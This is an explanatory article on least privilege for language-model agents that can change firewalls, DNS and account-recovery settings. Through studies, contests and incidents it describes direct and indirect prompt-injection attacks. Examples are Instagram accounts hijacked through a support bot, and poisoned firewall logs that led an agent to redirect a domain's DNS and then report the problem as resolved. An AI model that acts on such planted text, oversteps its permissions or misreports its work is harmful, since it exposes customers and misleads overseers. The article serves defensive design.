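# Least privilege for language-model agents that can reach firewalls and other security controls

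## What does it mean to give a language model access to a firewall?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text, and by itself it changes nothing outside the conversation. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to software tools, so that its output also causes actions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that works on a person's behalf by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. For example, if a user asks what recent emails say about an event, the agent searches the mailbox, opens the messages it finds and writes a summary to a file. Each step is a call to a separate piece of software.

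A customer-facing model, usually a support chatbot, takes messages from people the operator has no reason to trust. How much harm a stranger can do through it depends on the tools it can use. A tool that looks up opening hours exposes very little. The risk is greater when a tool can reach a security control, which is a system that determines what gets in or who may act.

A firewall is a security control that sits between two networks, typically the internet and a company's servers, and checks each connection against a list of rules. Each rule specifies a source address, a destination, a port (the number that tells a server which service the connection is for) and whether to allow or deny the connection. On many firewalls, the first matching rule decides, so a broad "allow" at the top of the list overrides any "deny" below it for the same traffic.

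A web application firewall (WAF) reads the contents of web requests and blocks those that look like attacks, such as database commands typed into a login form or hundreds of password guesses a minute from one address. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names like example.com into the numerical addresses of servers. It doesn't filter traffic, but it counts as a security control because whoever edits a domain's records decides which machine receives its visitors and mail. Access lists and the settings for login and account recovery are also security controls, since they determine who may act.

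Administrators change these systems through a management interface, which may be a web page, a command line or an interface for other programs. It is usually separate from the path that ordinary traffic takes. A program using the interface presents a credential, often a long secret string called a token. Some credentials are issued for a single task and soon expire, while a standing credential stays valid between tasks.

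### From a chat message to a changed rule

A web-hosting company has 40,000 tenants, or customers who share its infrastructure, and all 40,000 sites sit behind one firewall. (The company and all figures about it are invented.) The company's support assistant has a single tool for the firewall, which can edit any rule, and a standing credential that authorizes those edits. A customer who can no longer reach his own site asks the assistant in chat to unblock his IP address, 203.0.113.7.

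Ordinary code handles the message first. The chat software joins it to the operator's instructions, to a description of each tool and to whatever it has fetched from the customer's account, and passes all of this to the model as one run of text. The model then produces output. Because the tool descriptions show how to ask for a rule change, the output may look like this:

```
edit_rule(
  rule: "new",
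  position: 1,
  action: "allow",
  source: "203.0.113.7",
  destination: "all"
)
```

This is a tool call, a structured request from the model with a function name and arguments. It is only text until ordinary software reads it, confirms that the arguments have the right format, and runs the named function. The function attaches the company's credential and sends the request to the firewall's management interface. The interface verifies the credential, confirms that its account is allowed to edit rules, and adds the new rule to the list. The firewall applies the rule from the next connection onward. The software then passes a success message back to the model, which generates the sentence telling the customer that the block is gone.

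The model supplied the tool call and the closing sentence, and conventional code did the rest. Such code gives the same result for the same input, but Christodorescu and colleagues note that a model can give different outputs for the same prompt because it generates text using random sampling. They also warn that defences that rely on the model to spot and ignore malicious instructions can fail against attackers who adapt.

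The destination in the example is "all", so the call opens every site on the platform to the customer's address, although he asked about only one. Nothing after the model would catch this, since the format is correct and the credential covers every rule. The management interface also can't detect that a customer was involved, because the request arrives under the company's own account.

The assistant in the example has neither a policy check nor an approval gate, either of which could interrupt the chain. A policy check is ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses tool calls by fixed rules. Here, it could refuse any call whose destination is outside the customer's own site. An approval gate holds a proposed action until an authorised person accepts it.

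### Reading, proposing and applying

"Access to a firewall" can mean three quite different powers, and much depends on which one an operator has in mind.

An agent with read access can look up the firewall's state. It could tell the customer that a rule has blocked his address since two o'clock, after twenty failed logins. For many support requests, that explanation is most of what the customer needs. Read access still carries some risk, because a full rule list shows an attacker what the firewall lets through and may reveal other tenants' addresses.

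An agent that can propose a change writes a request into a queue. The firewall does not change until a person or a policy check accepts the proposal. A bad proposal wastes time, but it does damage only if the reviewer accepts it.

An agent has configuration authority if it can apply changes to how a security control behaves. The changes take effect as soon as the agent makes the tool call.

Older computer security vocabulary already covers the two ends of this scale, reading and writing. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access and gives the example of permission to read as opposed to permission to write. Proposing fits the same scheme, as permission to write to a queue but not to the firewall. An operator can therefore enforce it with ordinary access rights, without relying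 on an instruction in the model's prompt.

### Least privilege

The same 1975 paper is the standard source for least privilege, the principle for deciding which of these powers an operator should grant. Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder list this among eight design principles for protection mechanisms, on a page reproduced in *Principles*, Levchenko's (2017) slides for a university security course.

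Saltzer and Schroeder gave several reasons for least privilege. It limits the damage that an accident or error can cause. It also limits the number of interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They illustrated the principle with the firewall, in the builder's sense of a wall that keeps a fire from spreading. They argued that if a mechanism can provide such barriers inside a computer system, least privilege gives a reason to install them.

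Other principles on that page also apply to agents. "Fail-safe defaults" means that the system denies access by default and grants exceptions, an idea Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965. They preferred this approach because an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone, who complains, while an error in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, and it is the principle behind a policy check on each tool call. "Separation of privilege" means requiring two keys to open a lock, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, and an approval gate applies the same idea to an agent.

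Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can fix its permissions before anyone installs it, but an agent's task isn't known until a user describes it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs access to that issue and its comment box, but to nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then it may have read text written by strangers.

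In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) propose creating a new agent for each task, giving it only the data the task requires, and discarding it afterwards. They interpret least privilege to mean that any extra right granted for one action should lapse when the action ends. A standing credential that can edit any rule at any time is nearly the opposite of this. Limiting access is easier for the support desk than for the general browser agent, though, because the desk's operator knows in advance most of what customers ask for.

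### The confused deputy

Excess permission can do harm even when every program works as its author intended. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) recounts what he calls a nearly true story from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on which language features people used, and the staff gave it a licence to write to files in SYSX so that it could save those statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output.

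The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. Because the compiler held a licence for the directory, the operating system let it write over the billing records.

Hardy finds no faulty line of code to blame. The routine that wrote the output was correct until somebody added the licence. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program with its own authority that someone who lacks that authority induces it to use.

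Hardy thought it hopeless to make the compiler reject suspicious file names, since BILL was not the only sensitive file in the directory and some users might have legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy favoured capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability instead of a file name, so a user without one for BILL cannot direct the compiler to that file.

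The hosting company's arrangement has the same structure as Tymshare's. The company's standing credential corresponds to the compiler's licence, the customer's request to the file name, and the shared rule list to the directory containing the billing file. A customer may get a rule that is not his changed simply by asking, because the firewall checks the company's authority and not the customer's. The assistant is in one way easier to misuse than the compiler. Tymshare's user misdirected the output by supplying a single file name, whereas a customer's free text can affect which function the assistant calls and every argument it passes.

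### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. It is direct if the outsider types it to the model, and indirect if the outsider plants it in something the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket.

Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to the mixing of code and data, which has caused problems since computers first held both in the same memory and which also lies behind many attacks on websites. The mixing goes further in an LLM agent because ordinary text steers what the agent does. It is hard to remove because agents need some of it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation also has to change an agent's behaviour, or the agent could not use the tool. They distinguish a useful instruction from an attack by where the text came from and how far it shifts the task, and current agents have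 little dependable information about where text came from.

At the hosting company, a direct attempt requires only opening a chat. An indirect attempt could come through a server log, if the assistant reads logs to find out why the firewall blocked someone. A web server may record the browser name that a visitor's software reports, and the visitor can set that name to any text.

### Excessive agency and its three causes

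The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most serious security risks in LLM applications. It calls the hosting company's mistake excessive agency. This risk ranks third in the current edition, published in August 2026, up from sixth in the previous one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP (2026) says the edition is based on expert judgement tested against thousands of real incidents.

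Prompt injection remains first in OWASP's top ten, although it would not make the list on recorded incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine reports OWASP's explanation that teams work hard against injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but an incident count cannot confirm it. OWASP's advice, which does not depend on the ranking, is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach.

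The 2026 edition keeps the three main causes from its predecessor, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. In the 2025 wording, the vulnerability exists regardless of why the model goes wrong, even if the cause is an ordinary mistake. If the customer asks for 203.0.113.7 and the model writes 203.0.113.0/24, the notation for a block of 256 addresses, the hosting company has the same problem as if an attacker had caused the error.

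OWASP illustrates the causes with an assistant that summarises a person's email. The assistant's plugin can also send email, so an attacker sends the person a message that tricks the model into forwarding private information to the attacker. Each cause has its own remedy, which has a counterpart at the hosting company.

| Cause | Remedy for the email assistant | Remedy for the hosting assistant |
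|---|---|---|
| Too much functionality | Use a plugin that can only read mail | Replace the general rule editor with a function that unblocks one address |
| Too many permissions | Connect to the mail service with read-only rights | Use a credential that covers only the rules of the tenant in the chat |
| Too much autonomy | Make the user review each draft and press "send" | Hold the change until an authorised person accepts it |

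These remedies do not substitute for one another. If the company writes the narrow function but leaves the old credential in place, a bug in the function or a thief who copies the token can expose the whole rule list. OWASP gives a very similar example of excessive permissions, in which a tool meant to read one user's documents connects through an account with access to everybody's. If the company instead narrows the credential and keeps the general editor, the other 39,999 tenants are safe, but the model can still delete every rule that protects the customer in the chat.

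Even with a narrow function and a narrow credential, the agent can still unblock an address that the firewall was right to block. Suppose an attacker has stolen a tenant's support login, and the firewall has blocked his address for guessing passwords. He can ask the agent to unblock it, and both the function and the credential allow that change. Only a check on whether this particular change should happen would stop him. OWASP's list puts logging and rate limits on tool calls last, as measures that reduce damage but do not prevent it. For a firewall, a rate limit may reduce the damage very little, because it took only one call to open the 40,000 sites.

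## Why not simply instruct the model to refuse bad requests?

The hosting company's easiest safeguard would be to add a rule to the assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes and the chat software places ahead of every conversation. The rule could tell the assistant to unblock an address only for the customer's own site and to refuse any other change to the firewall. The assistant would probably follow this rule in most conversations. But the rule would not be access control, because the model receives it as text along with the rest of the conversation.

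Access control is code that checks who is requesting what against a list of permissions. It then allows or denies the request, and persuasive wording doesn't affect the result. The firewall's management interface does this when it checks a credential.

Software converts the rule in the system prompt, the tool descriptions, any lines from a server log and the customer's message into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. From the whole sequence, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one and adds it to the end. It repeats this until it has completed a reply or a tool call.

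When the company's rule works, it does so by making the tokens of a refusal more likely. The customer's message is in the same sequence and changes the same probabilities. The chat software puts markers between the company's text and the customer's, and developers train models to give the company's text more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and the training produces only a tendency that some messages overcome, so nothing in the model enforces a boundary between the rule and the customer's words.

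The rule also assumes that the model can recognise a bad request, but a better-worded prompt doesn't help it tell a blocked customer from a thief who has stolen that customer's login.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Web developers have dealt with a similar-looking problem. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname from a form. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change what the command does, and so read or alter the whole database.

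Parameterised queries fixed this. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database never interprets the surname as part of the command, whatever the visitor typed.

In December 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security, published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that prompt injection may never have a cure. David C explains that a defence can enforce the separation between instructions and data in a database, but a language model has no such separation, since "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV asking for approval, and the model may act on it as if the recruiter had written it.

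Researchers are trying to detect injected instructions, to train models to rank instructions above anything in the data, and to mark the data more clearly. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, thinks these methods can make attacks harder. But they all try to separate instructions from data in a technology that doesn't inherently distinguish between them, and he warns buyers against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

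David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, as Hardy hoped to do with capabilities. David C calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy" because its operator can reduce the risk of confusion but cannot remove it. An operator should therefore plan for the worst that a stranger could do with direct access to the model's tools. David C wants most of the design effort to go into safeguards that don't depend on a model, including lower privileges whenever the model handles a stranger's text.

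This argument is based on how current models work, and its author says only that there is "a good chance" nobody will find a full cure. It doesn't rule out a future design with a separate channel for instructions. For the models on sale now, it implies that more text in the prompt, more training or a second model to check for attacks will make attacks succeed less often but won't reliably stop them all. Several large experiments provide evidence on this point.

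### Defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden content out of a model. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks, or with automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

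Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adjusted the attack each time. They proposed a text, checked how the defended model responded, scored the result, revised the text and repeated the process. They ran this loop with several kinds of software, including a search program that used an LLM to vary its best candidates. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The success rate rose above 90% against most of the defences.

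Two of the defences are similar to the hosting company's extra sentence. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text and tells the model not to obey instructions inside it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of it. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, the standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

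Special training did no better when tested the same way. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96%. Filters that screen text for attacks also failed. The search program got past three of the four more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office business, so a filter strict enough to catch them would have blocked much legitimate text too. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks using few resources.

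These rates are for a determined, well-equipped attacker. The attacks had no tight limit on computing power, and in the filter tests the search program had access to the filter's confidence score, which a stranger in a support chat would not have. Secrecy lowered the success rate against one defence, MELON, which runs the model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. The search program beat MELON 95% of the time with full information about how it worked and 76% of the time with none.

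From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, hosted a public contest that tested whole agents. The UK AI Security Institute and several model developers sponsored it. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated deployments. They succeeded more than 62,000 times and got every model to commit every type of violation they were asked to cause.

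Direct attacks, typed into the chat, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden tool actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. A support assistant that reads server logs is therefore probably easier to attack than one that reads only the chat. The organisers give the example of a malicious log entry that leads an agent to change file permissions across a system.

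The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks. A single attack per violation broke the models on 20% to 60% of the violations, and ten attacks broke most models on close to 100%. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to break, so the company could not count on its next model upgrade to solve the problem.

### What training and filters have achieved

Those results are from 2025, and the best models have become much harder to attack since then. The main evidence is in system cards, the documents in which developers report safety tests of a new model.

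OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a running service.

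OpenAI trained Astra with an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red evaluations in its internal tests, so the high scores may partly reflect familiar attacks. In an outside test, Gray Swan tested Astra, with its safeguards on, against 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests. It estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the remaining risk is much higher than the 99.79% figure suggests.

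Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, are lower still. The system card passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a success rate of 0.2% for a single indirect attack and 2.0% for an attacker with 15 attempts. The rates for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. The same passage gives GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's card gives it 27.0%, so the two developers did not use the same set of attacks. The fourfold difference between Opus 5 and Astra is therefore not a reliable measure of their relative safety.

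How often indirect attacks succeed depends heavily on which model an operator picks. In Gray Swan's own comparison, from December 2026, they compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The figure for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, was 94.3%. Models from the same developer also differ. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests, which makes its failure rate nearly fourteen times Astra's.

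VentureBeat reports that adding safeguards around the model, on top of its training, cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%. Instructions help too. OpenAI put its models into simulated workplaces full of ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, and counted how often they did harm without any attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol weakened a security setting in 8.1% of the relevant cases, but in only 1.9% when OpenAI added a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. Astra never weakened a setting, with or without the policy. The hosting company should write its rule into the system prompt, since doing so is easy and will prevent some mistakes.

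Prompt injection may be close to solved in some settings, but a test with no successful attacks cannot establish that the success rate is zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If 2.3% of all comparable scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable ones about one time in twenty. A new kind of attack can also succeed where earlier ones failed. According to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026), an outside firm found no successful attacks when it ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Anthropic's coding agent, but a researcher then reported success rates of roughly 60% to 80% on a small sample.

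### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A success rate per attempt tells the hosting company little until it knows how many attempts to expect. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

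If each attempt to get past the model's refusals has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. If the company switches to a model ten times as robust, with a 0.01% chance per attempt, the chance over 1,000 attempts drops to about 9.5%, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts brings it back to about 63%.

An attacker can realistically make that many attempts through an open chat window. Sending a message takes almost no effort or money, and after a refusal the attacker can start a new conversation in which the assistant has no record of the last one. He can also automate the messages. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that is itself a trained model, and Nasr and colleagues built theirs partly from existing methods. Con artists also trick human support staff into mistakes, but a person would notice the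 same caller trying for the thousandth time.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives an idea of what motivated people will do. In a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages trying to break AI models, an average of more than 1,200 each. They succeeded on 2.8% of attempts overall, with rates from 0.3% for the most robust model to 11.4% for the least. Unlike these contestants, most strangers in a support chat only want help. But all 40,000 tenants share one firewall, so the hosting company's n is the total for everyone who attacks the assistant.

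The formula's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Developers' own measurements show how far off its predictions can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts with strong attacks. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 ran in an agent that operates a computer through its screen, the success rate climbed to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. The table compares the measured rates with those the formula predicts from the first attempt.

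| Model | One attempt | Measured over several attempts | Predicted by the formula | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen-operating, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | almost 100% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% | Schneier on Security |
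| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% | Schneier on Security |

The measured rate is lower in every row, and the gap tends to widen as the number of attempts grows. This is probably because p is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Suppose half of all deployments are immune to attack, and each attempt on the other half succeeds 0.2% of the time. The average is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 attempts on each deployment, an attacker has got through in only 43% of them, compared with 63% if every deployment had the same 0.1% rate. Further attempts on the immune half never succeed.

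That is good news for deployments in general, but it may not be for the hosting company. If its assistant belongs to the vulnerable half, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 86%. The company can't tell from the published average which half its assistant is in.

The assumption can also fail in the attacker's favour, because people learn from their failures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. For every model, successes grew roughly linearly with attempts, so the crowd's overall success rate stayed about constant. This fits a fixed p quite well, but it hides the differences between participants, a few of whom were skilled and had a disproportionate influence on the results. In Gray Swan's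 contest of November 2026, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once.

So p depends on who is typing. It also changes once someone finds a wording that works, because they can reuse or share it. Dziemian and colleagues found general strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and several model families.

Participants in the contest could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, so the organisers treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks rather than an estimate for real use. But participants could not continue the conversation after the model's answer, whereas a customer in a support chat can.

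The company can also try to reduce n, the number of attempts an attacker gets. It can limit how many messages an account may send, and it can watch for failed tool calls, which David C recommends because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. These measures help most against an attacker who uses a single account and whose early attempts get as far as a tool call. If the assistant declines in words without calling a tool, there is no failed call to detect, and the company would have to search the conversations.

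### A refund and a firewall rule

The value of a low success rate depends on how much damage one success does. Suppose the assistant can also issue refunds of up to $50, and strangers make 1,000 attempts to get one they are not owed, each succeeding with probability p = 0.1%. The company should expect about one success and a loss of up to $50, which it can cover in its prices, as shops do with theft. If someone finds a wording that works every time, a daily limit on refunds caps the loss. Better training directly reduces the expected loss, since halving p halves it.

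With the firewall tool, the company should again expect one success in 1,000 attempts, but that success could open all 40,000 sites. Because the damage could come all at once rather than as many small losses, the company has to consider the chance of even one success. To keep that chance below about 1% over 1,000 attempts, p must be no higher than 1 in 100,000, which is a tenth of the failure rate implied by the 99.99% that OpenAI reports for Astra against direct attacks.

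It would be hard to confirm that a model had reached such a rate. Testers would need about 300,000 independent attempts without one success to show, with 95% confidence, that p is below 1 in 100,000. Even then, the result would hold only for the kinds of attack they had tried. Nasr and colleagues make the general point that failing to break a defence in testing does not prove that it is sound.

David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM. For the hosting company, that applies to an assistant that can edit any rule, but much less strongly to one whose worst possible tool call would unblock one address on one customer's site.

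## What has happened when models could change security settings?

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support tool that sent password-reset links at the request of anyone who opened a chat. Security researchers have also shown how an outsider could get an agent to redirect a company's web traffic and, in a separate finding, to create an administrator account. Neither finding has led to a known attack.

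### The Instagram takeovers

Meta announced an AI support assistant in December 2025. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports that Meta promised "faster and simpler" account recovery for locked-out users. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that in March 2026 Meta said it was bringing AI support to every Facebook and Instagram account and that the assistant would be able to reset passwords.

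To reset a password, a service usually emails a link to the address on file for the account, and whoever opens the link can choose a new password. The service treats access to the mailbox as proof of owning the account, so the procedure is safe only if the link goes to the right address.

Videos that hackers shared on the messaging service Telegram show a simple attack. The attacker opened a chat with the assistant, gave the username of the account he wanted, and asked the assistant to link it to his own email address. He said he would send back the code that arrived there.

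The attackers also used virtual private networks (VPNs) to make their connections appear to come from near the account's owner, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*. Engadget reports that the assistant apparently relied on the user's location when deciding whether to help. Location is weak evidence of identity, since VPNs are cheap and an owner's home city is often public.

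The attackers took over the Obama White House's old account, and 404 Media links the same method to takeovers of accounts belonging to the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force. Help Net Security cites the journalist Brian Krebs's report that the attackers also targeted short usernames, which sell for high prices on underground markets. Some victims told 404 Media that they couldn't reach a human for help.

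The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, 44 days later. Attackers may have known about the flaw before April. Engadget cites a 404 Media report that Telegram users had been discussing it since March.

### How many accounts, and what two-factor login prevented

The Maine filing lists 20,225 people as affected, 30 of them in Maine. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) points out that Meta regards this figure as an upper bound, whereas Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, writes that Meta notified "at least" that many.

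Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, explains that the count covers users who had no two-factor authentication, whose password someone had reset through the tool, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta calls this an upper bound because the accounts' real owners may have made some of the logins.

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone. According to Meta's letter, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned this on. The count of 20,225 leaves out accounts that two-factor authentication protected, so more reset links than that may have gone to strangers.

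Unlike Meta, security researchers cited by Engadget said the takeovers worked even on accounts with two-factor login. Meta's version is probably more reliable, since Meta has the login records and the public evidence is largely videos and screenshots. But if the researchers are right about even some accounts, Meta's method missed those victims, and 20,225 is not an upper bound.

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the reset links the tool had already sent. It also made potentially affected users pass a security check before they could get back into their accounts, and told them to reset their passwords. The letter says Meta will fix the missing email check before it relaunches the tool, but gives no date for a relaunch. Meta also said it was reviewing similar recovery procedures on its other platforms.

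There appears to be no public record of a lawsuit over the incident or of an inquiry by Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Meta in the European Union. Meta itself wrote the notices it filed with the attorneys general of Maine and Nebraska, so the filings don't independently confirm its explanation of the cause.

### Was the chatbot fooled?

The press reports and Meta's letter differ on which part of the system failed. Whittaker writes that hackers repeatedly tricked the chatbot into handing over accounts. Aiden Sinnott, a researcher at the security company Sophos, called the incident a form of prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*, a Ukrainian summary of The Guardian's reporting. In its letter, Meta says that the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path".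 Because of the bug, the system did not check that the email address a person gave matched the one on the account.

The accounts also differ on what the attackers changed. In the video that 404 Media describes, the attacker asks the assistant to attach a new address to the account, which would alter its recovery settings. In Meta's letter, the attacker asks for a reset link and the system sends it to an address unconnected to the account. That would misdirect one message but leave the settings unchanged until the attacker logged in.

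If press reports are right, the model helped determine whether the new address was accepted, and the attackers' messages influenced the result. Meta would then need a model that is harder to manipulate, which would probably reduce the takeovers without ending them. Meta would also need to consider every other function the assistant could call, because similar messages might trigger those too.

If Meta is right, the model only passed on an address, as it would for an honest user. A model that resisted every prompt injection would have done the same, and an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have sent the same link. Meta's engineers would then need to look for other routes into account recovery that skip the check, and the review of similar procedures suggests that they are doing so.

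The videos don't show which explanation is right, because they show the request and the result but not the code in between. Meta can see the code, but it promoted the assistant as an improvement in account security, so it has an interest in calling the failure an ordinary bug. On balance, the attackers' wording makes Meta's explanation more likely, because the request that 404 Media quotes contains no false claim of authority and no attempt to override the assistant's instructions. An account owner who had changed email provider might write much the same thing. Sinnott's label fits best if Meta had told the model to refuse such requests, and nothing in the letter suggests that it had.

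Even so, "functioned as intended" describes only the chat component. Meta connected it to a recovery system that acted on an unverified address and released the two together to the public, so users were exposed to the bug regardless of which team's code contained it.

The fix is the same whether an attacker manipulated the model or the model simply passed on what it received. Ordinary code should compare the address with the one on file before any link is sent. But people who have lost access to their old mailbox will also fail this comparison, and they are among those who most need account recovery, so they will need another way to prove who they are.

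The hosting company could easily make the same mistake. If its assistant puts whatever site the customer names into the tool call, a customer could reach someone else's site by naming it. The software behind the tool has to look up which sites belong to the logged-in account, because the model has only what the customer typed.

### A blocked request that led to a DNS change

On 9 August 2026, Tenet Security demonstrated an indirect prompt injection technique it called Ghostjacking at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Tenet is an Israeli start-up that sells protection against misbehaving agents.

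The demonstration used Cloudflare, which runs firewalls and DNS for other companies' websites. Customers can therefore manage a domain's DNS records with the same provider that logs the requests its web application firewall blocks. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the steps of the attack.

The attacker sent a web request that the firewall was sure to block, and included text written for an agent to find. The firewall blocked the request and logged it, including the planted text. When an analyst later asked an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent mistook the text for a genuine security finding and changed the domain's DNS records to fix the supposed problem.

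The agent altered an A record, which maps a domain name to a server's numerical address, and added a CNAME record, which makes one domain name an alias for another. Together, these changes let the attacker receive the company's web traffic and email. The agent then reported the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

The firewall worked correctly throughout. It kept the malicious request away from the company's servers and recorded its exact text, as investigators would want. But it couldn't protect visitors once DNS sent them somewhere else, because their traffic no longer passed through it.

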